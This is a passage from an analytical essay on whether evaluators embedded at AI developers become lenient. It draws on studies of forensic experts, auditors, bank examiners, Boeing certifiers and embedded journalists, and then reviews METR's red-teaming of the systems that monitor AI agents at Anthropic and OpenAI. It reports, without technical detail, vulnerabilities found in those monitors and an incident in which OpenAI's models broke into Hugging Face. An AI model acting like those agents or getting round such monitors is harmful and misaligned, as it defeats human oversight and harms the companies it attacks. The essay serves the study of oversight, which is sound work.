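This comparison exaggerates the allegiance effect, because the 3% figure assumes that experts agree as closely as they do in research settings. These experts disagreed much more, even within the same side. On one file, the prosecution's experts gave scores from about 12 to 35. A gap of three points and an effect size of 0.7 imply a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution, one expert would score more than six points above another in about 16% of pairs without allegiance and about 31% with it. Allegiance therefore roughly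 doubled the number of large gaps, and ordinary disagreement accounts for the rest. That disagreement would remain even if AI evaluators had no ties to the developer, which is a reason to use more than one evaluator whether or not they are embedded.

The experiment also had no neutral group, so it can't show how far either side moved from an unbiased score. If both sides leaned equally, which is only a guess, each was off by about half the gap between them, or 0.28 to 0.43 standard deviations on the PCL-R. Among borderline findings, a lean of that size would cut the share of "serious" ratings from 50% to between 34% and 39%. The smaller lean on the Static-99R would cut it to between 42% and 47%. Short describes a study of 261 Canadian sentencing decisions in which researchers did their own scoring of offenders and found that the prosecution's experts had tended to score too high. There were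 too few defence experts to conclude much about them.

Not every expert leaned towards their assigned side, and the researchers could not work out which ones would. Experience, specialty and attitudes towards sex offenders made no difference, and the effect did not come from a few extreme scorers. In follow-up surveys described in the project report on Grantome, the experts agreed that allegiance was a problem in their field, but most thought they were relatively free of it. Public-sector experts suspected private practitioners, and older clinicians suspected younger ones. So when an evaluator says that working alongside the developer's staff has not influenced them, this is weak evidence even if they are sincere.

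### Why one instrument shifted more than the other

The simplest explanation is that the experts had more to interpret when scoring the PCL-R. An expert who has just heard that the prosecution only brings the worst offenders to trial may read a confident answer in an interview as glibness, but the remark cannot change the offender's age or number of convictions. Palo Alto University also links the larger effect to the clinical inference that the PCL-R requires.

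That explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of only two instruments, which differ in more than how subjective they are. The Static-99R also left room for bias. Although it mostly counts facts, experts' scores on one file ranged from 2 to 10.

A more objective score can also move the bias to a later step. *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases* (Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 109 experts about how they report the score to a court. An expert has to choose which group of past offenders to compare the person with, and the same score implies a much higher chance of reoffending in some groups than in others. Two experts could therefore agree on every item in the form and still give the court opposite impressions of the risk. Experts who usually worked for the prosecution were more likely to favour the high-risk comparison group.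 Nobody had assigned these experts to a side, though, so the difference may reflect who chooses to work for whom.

### When the evidence leaves room

McAuliff and Arter (2016) tested whether the quality of the evidence matters. They sent 100 experts on witness suggestibility a police interview with a five-year-old girl who had allegedly been abused. Some experts got a version with few leading questions and similar flaws, and others got one with many. They also randomly varied whether the prosecution or the defence asked for the expert's help.

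The experts listed what they would focus on if they testified. When the interview was fairly sound, their lists favoured the side they were assigned to. When it was badly flawed, they focused on its faults whichever side they were on. (The title of Palo Alto University's summary of the study, *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, reverses this finding.) The finding fits the experiments on punishing one's own group, where people judged plainly bad conduct the same way in both groups. McAuliff and Arter add that most real evidence is of middling quality, so experts in practice will often have room to favour their side.

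The experts tended to emphasise points that favoured the side that engaged them, but their ratings of the interview's quality and the child's accuracy did not differ significantly by side.

In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave an ambiguous abuse case to 159 psychologists and psychology students who knew how to assess a witness's credibility. They told each participant that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court had engaged them. Participants working for the defence put significantly more weight on evidence against the witness than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer, but their credibility ratings did not differ significantly.

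The contrast between emphasis and ratings in this second study is weaker than it looks. The assigned side accounted for about 3.9% of the variation in emphasis (p = 0.047) and 3.6% of the variation in ratings (p = 0.060), so the two results fall just either side of the usual 0.05 cut-off. On average, participants working for the defence put the chance that the allegations were true at about 20 out of 100, compared with 27 for those working for the victim's lawyer and 28 for those working for the court. It would be unwise to conclude that the assigned side doesn't affect ratings.

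But if emphasis does shift more easily than ratings, a developer's critics could miss the bias by comparing only ratings. An embedded evaluator might give a monitoring system the same overall rating as an outsider would, but spend four pages on what the system catches and one paragraph on what it misses.

### Auditors, agents and advocates

Forensic experts may feel that helping their side is part of the job. Financial auditors are a closer match for embedded evaluators, because they must impartially judge the company that hires them. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from a large American firm five cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half read that they worked for an outsider considering investing in the company.

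The company's auditors approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the investor's auditors. The reported averages and standard deviations give an effect size of about 0.37. The company's auditors also leaned towards the company in their own valuations, but not significantly. These differences came from a few words in a hypothetical case, with no client to meet and no fee to lose. The auditors also had good reason to guard against bias, because their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had recently left Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. However, an investor might prefer a cautious auditor, so part of the gap may come from extra strictness among the investor's auditors.

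Moore and colleagues then tested whether money or personal contact causes the bias. They recruited 112 people, mostly in their twenties, and put them in groups of four: a buyer and a seller of a company, and an agent to advise each. All four read the same information. Each agent saw the client's valuation, gave advice, and then wrote a private valuation that only the experimenter would see. An agent whose private valuation came within $3 million of an expert panel's estimate earned a $3 bonus, on top of a fee of around $9.

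The panel had valued the company at $14 million. In private, the sellers' agents valued it at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million, a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations. Paying for accuracy did not remove the bias. The agents' valuations also correlated with their own client's (0.63), which suggests that seeing the client's number first influenced them. But the agents' role still affected their valuations after the researchers controlled for that number.

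Some agents received a flat fee, some a share of the client's gain and some only the hope of further business. The type of pay made no significant difference to their private valuations, and Moore and colleagues conclude that being accountable to a client influenced beliefs more than money did. But the experiment had only 56 agents across six combinations of role and pay, so it could easily have missed a sizeable effect of money. It is safer to conclude that agents don't need a financial stake to lean towards their client's side, since those on a flat fee did so too.

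The final experiment varied how well agents knew their clients. Some agents never met their client, some sat beside them, and some chatted with them for a few minutes. The difference was again not significant, although agents who never met their client leaned by $1.4 million on average and the others by $3.5 million. Because the contact was so brief, the result is weak evidence about the effect of sharing an office for months.

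Agents noticed the bias but underestimated it. In this last experiment, the sellers' agents thought their role had raised their valuations by $1.1 million, but their valuations were actually $2.4 million above the panel's. When the researchers let agents bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the panel's, 57% took the bet, but only 25% of all agents were that close. An evaluator who tries to correct for allegiance will therefore probably correct too little.

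One explanation is that people interpret evidence differently when they already know their side. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, tested this with a lawsuit over a road accident. Participants played the plaintiff or the defendant, predicted what a judge would award, named a fair settlement and then negotiated. When they learned their role before reading the case, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Learning it afterwards also brought the two sides' predictions much closer together. An evaluator who reads a developer's test results before joining its team might likewise judge them more fairly, although embedded evaluators see most of their evidence only after they join.

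Arguing for a side also changes what people believe about it. *The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices* (Melnikoff and Strohminger, 2020) reports ten experiments with 3,104 people. An incentive to advocate for someone was enough to change participants' beliefs about that person's character and guilt. The effect persisted when participants were paid for accurate beliefs, and it appeared among practising lawyers, whose training is supposed to prevent it. An evaluator who has spent a week helping a developer write the strongest possible safety case (the argument that a model is safe enough to use) is therefore probably a poor choice to review it.

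### Warnings and structured methods

If people can't correct for the bias by themselves, a reminder or a better procedure might help. Most attempts so far have failed, but several were too small to prove much.

Short had 38 people read a police interrogation along with material from the defence, and reminded some of them that an expert's duty is to be impartial. The reminder did not reduce the bias, but with about 19 people in each group, the experiment had only about a one in three chance of detecting a medium-sized improvement. The result is therefore stronger evidence that a reminder does not eliminate the bias than that it has no effect.

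Otzipka and Volbert tried the analysis of competing hypotheses, a method designed for intelligence analysts. Half their participants listed the relevant evidence in a matrix and marked whether each item fitted each of three explanations: that the abuse had happened, that the witness was lying, or that other people had influenced the witness's memory. They removed the items that fitted all three equally well, then favoured the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method had no significant effect on their ratings or their choice of evidence. Participants who used the matrix on behalf of the defence made the most one-sided selections of any group.

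Otzipka and Volbert also review earlier work by Sauerland and colleagues, who found that neither telling people to consider both sides nor giving them alternative scenarios helped. Arbiyah and colleagues later used the same letters from opposing lawyers and could not produce an allegiance effect. The effect evidently does not always occur, at least when a letter is the expert's only tie to a side.

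Structure reduced the bias in the Static-99R but not in the matrix, probably because the Static-99R fixes in advance which facts count and how many points each is worth, while users of the matrix still choose the evidence and decide what it means. A checklist for AI evaluators could fail in the same way as the matrix. If it asks them to "list the main weaknesses of the monitor", they can choose to list mild ones. Asking them to "run these 200 attacks and report how many it missed" would remove that choice.

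### Can loyalty to other evaluators help?

Auditors also have ties to their profession and firm, and an embedded evaluator has ties to colleagues at the outside organisation. *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game* (King, 2000; final version published 2002) tested whether such ties can counter a tie to the client. The participants were 44 pairs of university students. In each round, a manager chose how much of an investor's money to steal, while an auditor guessed the amount. A trusting guess led to a cheap but weak audit, and an auditor who missed the theft might have to pay damages at the end.

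In some pairs, the manager could win the auditor's trust. For the first five rounds, both players earned a flat 50 cents whatever they did, so honesty cost the manager nothing, and the auditor then saw what the manager had done. The manager could also send promises that nobody enforced. Separately, King made some auditors into a group by having them wear name tags and work on a quiz together, and told them that whoever ended up with the highest damages would be identified to the rest.

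| Setting | Auditors' guesses that trusted the manager | Managers' choices at the lowest level of theft | Managers' choices at the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 42% | 24% | 46% |
| Manager could build trust | 68% | 24% | 62% |
| Auditors formed a group | 31% | 41% | 34% |
| Both | 48% | 25% | 51% |

The promises and early good behaviour raised trust from 42% to 68%, even though the managers became no more honest and stole the maximum more often. Adding the group lowered trust to 48%. King concludes that group affiliation can neutralise the bias, and uses this result to dispute a well-known claim by Bazerman and others that auditors cannot be impartial under existing arrangements.

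The result is encouraging, but it comes from only 11 pairs in each setting. King's main analysis treats about 200 decisions per setting as independent. Counting each person once gives the same pattern with less statistical certainty. Group members also faced public embarrassment for missing a theft, so fear of embarrassment, rather than belonging to a group, may explain the entire result.

The group made auditors more suspicious, but not necessarily more accurate. When there was a group but managers could not build trust, auditors expected the highest level of theft in 49% of their guesses, but managers chose it only 34% of the time. For a safety evaluator, too much suspicion may be a less serious mistake than too little. But a developer that expects every ambiguous finding to count against it has a reason to show evaluators less.

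If King's result carries over, an evaluator who regularly presents findings to colleagues outside the developer should be less trusting than one who works there alone. This would require that the colleagues could tell when the evaluator had missed something. In King's game the damages revealed this automatically, but a fault that an evaluator misses in an AI system may stay hidden for years.

### How much of this is group membership?

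Because the experts were randomly assigned to sides, none of these experimental results can come from lawyers or companies picking sympathetic experts. But random assignment does not show that belonging to a side causes the bias. Murrie's experts had a client, a fee, a hint of future work and a lawyer who told them what his side believed. Moore's agents had a client whose number they saw before giving their own. McAuliff and Arter's experts knew what kind of testimony each side would find useful. Any of these influences could shift an expert's judgement even if the expert did not feel part of a team.

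The effect sizes suggest that group membership alone explains only a small part of the lean. The closest comparable effect in minimal groups was about 0.19. The auditors' lean was about twice as large, the PCL-R gaps were three to four times as large, and the gap between Moore's agents was 1.2. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the studies involve different kinds of judgement and the professional experiments compare two opposing sides. Even so, a group label is unlikely to explain most of a gap as large as 1.2.

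One auditing experiment, *The effects of group affiliation and expectation formation on judgment skepticism*, came closer to testing membership by itself. People reviewed an earlier judgement from either their own firm or a competitor. Affiliation did not significantly change how much they disagreed with it, though it did affect how confident they felt. People who formed their own expectation before seeing the earlier judgement disagreed with it more. However, when Moore and colleagues had some auditors work out the correct accounting before deciding whether to approve the company's version, the order made no difference. Having evaluators write down their own estimate before they read the developer's takes little enough effort to be worth trying, but the evidence for it is mixed.

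Embedded evaluators share only some of the conditions in these experiments. Nobody instructs them to take the developer's side, and finding faults is their job, so they should lean less than Moore's agents did. But they may hear the developer's view every working day for months, whereas Murrie's experts heard one side's view for 15 minutes. Murrie and colleagues thought their experiment understated the pressure in real cases, where experts spend weeks with the lawyer and decide for themselves what information to seek. The auditors' 0.37 is probably the best single guide, though a rough one, to how far a professional with a duty of impartiality would lean.

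### Which AI assessment tasks are most exposed?

If subjectivity explains the difference between the PCL-R and the Static-99R, the risk of leniency should vary widely between tasks within one safety assessment. Nobody has tested this with AI evaluators, so the following classification is inferred from how much judgement each task requires.

| Task | Closer to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Counting how many of a fixed set of attacks a monitor catches | Static-99R | Anyone who reruns the set should get nearly the same number. |
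| Scoring a model on hacking tasks that software checks | Static-99R | The program either gets in or it does not. |
| Checking whether a monitor receives the logs of a particular tool | Static-99R | The logs settle the question. |
| Grading a model's advice on a dangerous experiment against a rubric | In between | The rubric narrows the choice, but the grader decides whether a vague step would really help someone. |
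| Reading transcripts to decide whether a model meant to deceive | PCL-R | The evaluator infers a disposition from behaviour, much as with glibness. |
| Deciding whether an attack on a safeguard was realistic | PCL-R | There is no agreed standard, and the developer's staff will usually have a view. |
| Deciding whether the evidence supports a claim of low risk | PCL-R | The evaluator has to weigh unlike kinds of evidence against each other. |

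The evaluation tasks most like scoring the PCL-R are also the ones where working inside the developer's team helps evaluators most. Judging whether an attack is realistic requires knowledge of the company's systems, and the people best placed to provide it are those who built the safeguard being tested.

Tasks in the upper half of the table are not objective throughout either. Murrie's experts all received the same files, but an evaluator chooses the attacks and decides when to stop, so even an accurate catch rate can be misleadingly favorable to the developer. The evaluator also chooses what to compare the result with, which leaves room for bias, as it did for the experts reporting Static-99R scores. The same hacking score can look more or less alarming depending on whether the evaluator compares the model with a skilled professional, a novice or last year's model. Fixing the attacks, the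 effort and the comparison before the work starts would remove some of these choices. It would also prevent an evaluator from following up an unexpected lead, unless the plan sets aside time for that and the report keeps those results separate.

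## Do evaluators who work on site come to identify with their hosts?

In the experiments with forensic experts and auditors, the tie to one side lasted minutes or hours. In practice, auditors may work with the same client for a decade, and some bank examiners have a desk inside the bank. People in these jobs can come to *identify* with the organisation they check, meaning that they see belonging to it as part of who they are, even though someone else employs them.

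Researchers usually measure identification with a questionnaire. In *An Understanding of the Differences between Internal and External Auditors*, Burt (2014) used a version in which office workers rated how far they agreed with six statements, such as "When someone criticizes my organization, it feels like a personal insult". Another statement is about usually saying "we" rather than "they" when talking about the organisation, so an embedded evaluator who had begun to talk about "our monitor" would score higher on it.

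### Auditors who feel close to their clients

Bamber and Iyer (2007), in *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity*, adapted this kind of measure for auditors and surveyed 252 of them. Auditors who identified more with a client were more likely to accept the accounting treatment the client preferred. Those who had more experience or identified more with their profession were less likely to do so.

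A Swedish survey gives a better idea of how common this is. In *Påverkar en identifiering med klienterna revisorers oberoende?* ("Does identifying with clients affect auditors' independence?"), Öhman and Svanberg (2015) sent questionnaires to 600 auditors at smaller firms and got 141 complete answers. Identification with clients averaged 2.73 on a five-point scale (standard deviation 0.69). If the scores are normally distributed, about a third of these auditors were above the midpoint. Identification with the profession averaged higher, at 3.31.

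The auditors who felt closer to a client accepted more of its accounting and admitted to more shortcuts, such as skimming documents, skipping parts of the check or relying on what managers told them. Most said they rarely did these things. In AI evaluation, the equivalent would be skipping a test. Auditors identified more with clients they had audited for longer, but no more with larger clients than with smaller ones, so fees are an unlikely source of the closeness.

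Two other surveys suggest how identifying with a client might affect an auditor's work. Badpa, Pourheidari and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Audit Evidence Weighting on Auditor Objectivity*, surveyed 181 auditors in Iran. Those who identified more with clients gave more weight to evidence in the client's favour, which was associated with accepting the client's position. *Client-identified auditor's initial negotiation tactics* asked 152 Swedish audit partners how they would negotiate with their largest client over a hypothetical disagreement. Partners who identified more with clients were more likely to say they would concede or compromise. An embedded evaluator faces a similar choice when the developer sends back comments on a draft.

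None of these surveys can show that closeness causes leniency. An auditor whose client keeps honest books has good reason both to like the client and to accept its figures. Leniency could also cause closeness, if auditors who have given way to a client then conclude that they must think highly of it. The response rate in the Swedish survey was only 24%, so the auditors who answered may not be typical.

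### Closeness without any history

Experiments can avoid some of these problems. *The Effects of Client Identity Strength and Professional Identity Salience* (Bauer, 2015) reports two experiments with auditors who had no previous dealings with the client. Those who identified more with the client because they shared its values agreed more with its preferred accounting treatment. The difference disappeared when Bauer first reminded the auditors of their professional identity, which also made them more sceptical in general.

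This is a concern for embedded evaluation because many evaluators already share the developer's stated values when they arrive, and keeping visits short would not change that.

Bauer's thesis, *The Effects of Situated Client Identity and Professional Identity Salience* (2011), reported two experiments, one on an ambiguous accounting question and one on a question with a clear answer. Closeness to the client made a difference on the ambiguous question, but the result on the clear one was inconclusive. This roughly fits the forensic experiments, although an inconclusive result is weaker evidence than a finding of no difference.

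According to Newswise, audit firms have competed for business since the 1980s by keeping clients close and satisfied, and new research suggests that this makes auditors identify too closely with clients. Open pressure from a client may be less effective. Smith School of Business describes research in which German auditors, and American ones in a reanalysis of a 2003 experiment, were less willing to accept the client's preferred aggressive accounting when they felt more pressure. Salterio, one of the researchers, says there that he has "never met an auditor who wants to be bribed", but he has met many who identify with the client's managers. If this carries over to AI evaluation, a developer that fights every finding may provoke resistance, and an evaluator may find a friendly and helpful developer harder to criticise.

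### Are insiders more lenient than outsiders?

If identification alone determined how lenient auditors are, a company's own auditors would be more lenient than visiting ones. The evidence on this is mixed. Burt cites field data from Bedard and Graham (2011), in which internal auditors typically rated weaknesses in a company's controls as less severe than external auditors did. (Controls are procedures that prevent errors and fraud, such as requiring a second signature on a contract.) But it is hard to tell from field data whether the internal auditors were more lenient or knew the company better.

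Stefaniak, Houston and Cornell (2012) ran an experiment in which internal and external auditors evaluated a weakness, and did not find that the internal auditors were more lenient. Burt describes the result in one place as internal auditors possibly being stricter, and in another as no overall difference. Either result is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that belonging to an organization makes auditors lenient. Internal auditors will have to live with any fault that goes uncorrected, and they may think a loyal employee should find faults.

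A later experiment, *Management's Reporting Motives and the Leniency of Auditors' Internal Control Evaluations* (2023), compared external auditors and in-house internal auditors with a third group, outsourced internal auditors. This group is more relevant to embedded evaluators because its members do an insider's job while working for another firm. They identified with the company about as much as the in-house auditors did, but were more lenient on average.

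This may be the most worrying result in the auditing literature, because an embedded evaluator's position looks most like that of an outsourced internal auditor. The two groups had similar levels of identification, which suggests that identification is not the only concern. The difference between them may arise because an outsourced auditor's firm can lose the contract. If so, the result should apply less to an evaluator like METR, which takes no fee but still depends on access. Or in-house auditors may feel more secure about criticising their own company. The auditors were not randomly assigned to these jobs, so the groups may have differed from the start.

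External auditors in the same experiment were more lenient when managers' motives seemed less self-serving. The researchers think this is because external auditors come to identify with a company through its managers. They found no evidence of either pattern among in-house auditors. An AI evaluator who deals mainly with a developer's sincere and likeable safety staff might likewise judge the whole company by them.

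### Does a reminder of the profession help?

Burt tested a remedy on 83 internal auditors. Some imagined assessing controls in their own company, and others in a division that the company had just bought. About half of each group first read a summary of their professional body's code of ethics and confirmed that they would follow it, while the others read an unrelated news article. All of them, along with 34 external auditors, rated the severity of the same four weaknesses. The scores that follow are points above or below the overall average on a seven-point scale.

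| Who rated the weaknesses | Without the code | After reading the code |
|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors, own company | −0.27 | +0.33 |
| Internal auditors, newly bought division | +0.03 | −0.08 |

The external auditors averaged −0.01. Without the code, internal auditors rated their own company's faults about a quarter of a point less severe than the external auditors did, an effect size of roughly 0.37. After reading the code, they were stricter than the external auditors. The code raised the severity of their ratings by about 0.9 standard deviations, a very large effect for a page of principles.

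Burt's analysis treats each person's four ratings as if they came from four people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. If each auditor counts once, the initial leniency could easily be chance, but the effect of the code probably isn't. That effect comes from two groups with only 43 auditors between them, though. Auditors may also have guessed why they were shown a code of ethics just before being asked for a rating, and nobody checked whether they would still be stricter a month later.

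A reminder to be impartial had no measurable effect in Short's experiment with interrogation material. Burt's participants may have responded because they read the rules of a profession they already belonged to and promised to keep them. The effect seems to depend on whether people have their profession in mind at the moment of judgement. In Bauer's thesis, auditors who identified more strongly with the profession did not disagree more with the client, even after a prompt. In the American and Iranian surveys, stronger identification with the profession went with less acquiescence, but in the Swedish survey it made no difference.

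Fuller, Riley and Stuart (2023), in *Antecedents and Outcomes of Auditor Identities*, reviewed research on how auditors identify with the client, the firm, the team and the profession, and found few studies of how these four identities interact. That is a serious gap for anyone designing an embedded team, whose members would have all four at once. Even so, it would take little effort to have embedded evaluators reread and sign their own organisation's standards immediately before they rate severity, and this would probably help more than having them sign once on arrival.

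A code can also make outsiders too trusting. Burt told some of the external auditors that a client's internal auditors had to follow the code. Those auditors rated their willingness to rely on the internal auditors' work at 4.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.8 among those who were not told, despite having seen no evidence that the code had improved the work. Readers of an AI safety assessment could make the same mistake if it opened with a page about the evaluator's commitment to independence.

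### What staff will tell an insider

Evaluators who are close to their hosts have a large advantage because people talk to them. Burt asked 85 office workers who had dealt with auditors to imagine that one was about to interview them. Thirty-eight imagined an internal auditor who worked two floors below and had sat in the same training sessions, and the other 47 imagined an external auditor from a firm across town. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to mention each of four weaknesses.

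| Weakness | Would tell the internal auditor | Would tell the external auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Staff keep passwords to confidential client data on notes under their keyboards | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| Salespeople change contracts without approval | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Salespeople give discounts without recording them | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Expense claims for meals don't list who attended | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The insider's advantage was clear only for the two serious faults, and the gap for the passwords was about 0.6 standard deviations. Participants gave fear of repercussions and fear of hurting the company as stronger reasons for keeping quiet with the external auditor than with the insider, although these differences were borderline. They were describing what they would do in an imaginary company, so real disclosure could differ.

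AI companies have plenty of faults that, like the passwords under the keyboard, are known to the staff but not written down in any document. An embedded evaluator may not hear about all of them, because embedded evaluators usually publish their findings, whereas Burt's internal auditor reported to a committee of the company's board. An engineer who wants to protect the company could therefore see the evaluator as an outsider. The evaluator can overcome this by spending enough time with the staff to win their trust, but will probably come to like some of them in the process.

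Charnock and colleagues point out that inspectors already work on site in industries including banking, nuclear power and meat production. The most detailed record of how this trade-off works out over years comes from banking.

### Examiners with desks inside the bank

After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) drew on interviews with around two dozen people. One interviewee said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Capture means that a regulator has begun to serve the interests of the firms it regulates. The report also described staff who were afraid to speak up and looked for consensus before acting.

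METR's first pilot at Anthropic lasted about three weeks. But the report had no comparison group of examiners who worked elsewhere, and the interviewees were explaining a disaster after it had happened. The report also describes a workplace where people feared contradicting their superiors, which could explain their silence. An examiner can reach a harsh conclusion and keep quiet for fear of the boss, without feeling any affection for the bank.

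Carmen Segarra's case is just as hard to interpret. The New York Fed hired Segarra in 2011 and placed her at Goldman Sachs, where she concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed and pressed her to change her view, and the New York Fed dismissed her after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published parts of the recordings in 2014. In one excerpt, a senior Fed official calls a Goldman deal legal but shady, and the examiners then raise it with the bank quite cautiously. The New York Fed rejected the allegations about its supervision, and a court dismissed Segarra's lawsuit.

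The recordings are valuable because they captured people at work rather than answering a questionnaire about bias. But they cover one team at one bank, and they come from one party to a dispute. Segarra worked in the same building as her colleagues and did not soften her view, so placement alone cannot explain her colleagues' views. They had been there longer and had more reason to care about the long-term relationship with the bank, but they may also have honestly read the rules differently. US banking regulators later moved some examiners out of the banks they supervise, which shows that officials took the danger seriously but does not show how large it was.

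*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) studied American banks that federal and state examiners visit alternately on a fixed schedule, so neither the bank nor the examiner chooses who comes. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. The state examiners' leniency was related to the weight they gave the local economy and partly to their smaller resources. The study found no support for the idea that they were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. This is good evidence that the choice of examiner affects a bank's rating, and that career incentives need not be the reason. It does not isolate the effect of working on site, because both kinds of examiner visit the banks.

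Some quantitative evidence also favours keeping supervisors close to the banks they oversee. *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2021) studied Italian banks that were chosen almost at random for on-site inspection. After an inspection, banks were more likely to reclassify loans as bad, which suggests that they had been hiding losses and that the inspectors made them stop. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) found that when an American regulator closed some of its local offices, the banks those offices had supervised took on more debt and became more likely to fail than similar banks nearby.

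Closing local supervisors' offices made banks riskier, which would be surprising if those supervisors had mostly been doing the banks favours. On balance, being near the bank seems to have helped. But these studies support going on site more clearly than staying there, because an inspector who visits for some weeks or drives over from a local office is in a different position from one with a permanent desk at the bank.

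### Boeing's own staff as certifiers

Aircraft certification goes further than embedding evaluators, because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' own employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. The manufacturer pays these employees, but they are supposed to represent the regulator. The AI equivalent would be a developer's employees evaluating its models on behalf of a regulator.

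Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a 2020 report on an investigation by a US House of Representatives committee, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this and did not tell the agency.

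The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2021 that the FAA had not fully understood the Boeing 737 MAX's flight control software when it certified the aircraft. The FAA's independent staff therefore did not know what to ask, and the people with access inside Boeing said nothing. An outside evaluator with no one inside the developer would be in the same position as the FAA.

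When evaluators side with their hosts, pressure explains it at least as much as loyalty does. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey obtained by the House committee, 39% of the employees authorised to do certification work for the FAA said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. An expert panel that reviewed Boeing for the FAA in 2024 found that the company had reorganised its certification staff to reduce interference, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

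The investigations also worked backwards from two accidents, without comparing them to a matching set of aircraft that the FAA's own engineers had certified from start to finish. The House committee heard from FAA staff whose managers had overruled their technical objections at Boeing's urging, so employing the certifiers elsewhere would not have removed the pressure. The Boeing case is most directly a warning about internal red teams, whose members depend on the developer for their pay and promotion. Embedded evaluators have safer salaries, but those who hope the developer will hire them later have some of the same reasons to keep quiet.

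### Reporters who travelled with the troops

For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American military attached hundreds of journalists to its units. They ate and slept alongside the soldiers and depended on them for safety. Other journalists covered the same war from elsewhere, so the two groups could be compared directly.

*Embedding Journalists in Military Combat Units* (Pfau, Haigh and colleagues, 2004) analysed newspaper stories from the first days of the war. Embedded reporters' stories were more favourable to the military in overall tone and in how they portrayed individual soldiers. They also focused more on single events and gave less of the wider context.

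This fits the idea that people write more kindly about those they live with, even when they have a professional duty of independence, as these reporters did. But the embedded reporters also saw different things. A reporter who rides with an advancing unit sees soldiers being brave and tired, and has little chance to interview a family whose house the unit has shelled. Editors also decided which reporters to send where, and the military's rules limited what embedded reporters could publish. Any of these could make a story kinder even if the reporter felt no attachment to the soldiers.

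Lindner (2009), in *Among the Troops*, gives some reason to think the vantage point mattered a great deal. He compared 742 articles by 156 journalists who were embedded, stationed in Baghdad or working independently. Embedded reporters wrote mostly about soldiers and relied on them as sources, while reporters in Baghdad wrote much more about the war's effects on Iraqi civilians. Separating attachment from access would require both kinds of reporter to write about the same event from the same notes, which was not possible in either study.

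Access is a more worrying explanation than attachment in one respect, because a sense of professional duty does not correct for it. An evaluator who sits with the monitoring team could report accurately on everything they see and still miss agents running on a system the team does not monitor. Where evaluators sit, and whether they move around the company, might matter as much as whether they stay impartial.

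## What does the record of embedded evaluation at AI companies show?

AI companies have hosted outside evaluators for only about nine months, and METR, a small nonprofit, took part in most of the engagements. The record therefore mostly covers METR's dealings with two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Three weeks at Anthropic

An Anthropic employee had the idea for the first exercise, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that watch Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR (2026) wrote a 26-page report on the results. Anthropic received the full report, and some of METR's own staff received a redacted version. Detailed findings became public in May.

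Anthropic had a good reason to limit copies, because someone could misuse a list of ways to get past a monitor. But the limit meant that most of the evaluator's colleagues could not check the work. The group in King's auditing game probably made auditors more suspicious because it would find out who had missed a theft. Few people at METR could have found out about a lenient judgement, and the people best placed to notice one worked for Anthropic.

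METR's announcement ended by inviting other developers to get in touch about similar exercises. A nonprofit that wants to spread a useful practice would naturally do this, but the invitation also means the report had to appeal to future hosts while criticising the current one.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. By 28 July, according to METR's *Updates*, METR had published a proposal on what outside investigators of such incidents should find out and what access they might need. It then studied how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together, in what it calls a "brief independent investigation". METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the incident on 30 September.

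An investigation like this leaves less room for leniency than a routine assessment, because it was already known that the models had broken into another company, and the victim could object to a whitewash. An evaluator could still be too lenient about the causes, for example when judging whether OpenAI should have foreseen the danger.

In a separate project, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. Their report, published on 22 October, described a number of new vulnerabilities. The most basic gap was in training. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) says that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards, when the testing began. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier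 model misalignment* (October 2026) says that the company now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

Using two people from different organisations improved on the March exercise. Each had a colleague on site who knew the same details but answered to a different employer, so anyone who wanted to soften a finding would have had to persuade the other person or hope that they were inclined to soften it too.

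### A METR team at Anthropic

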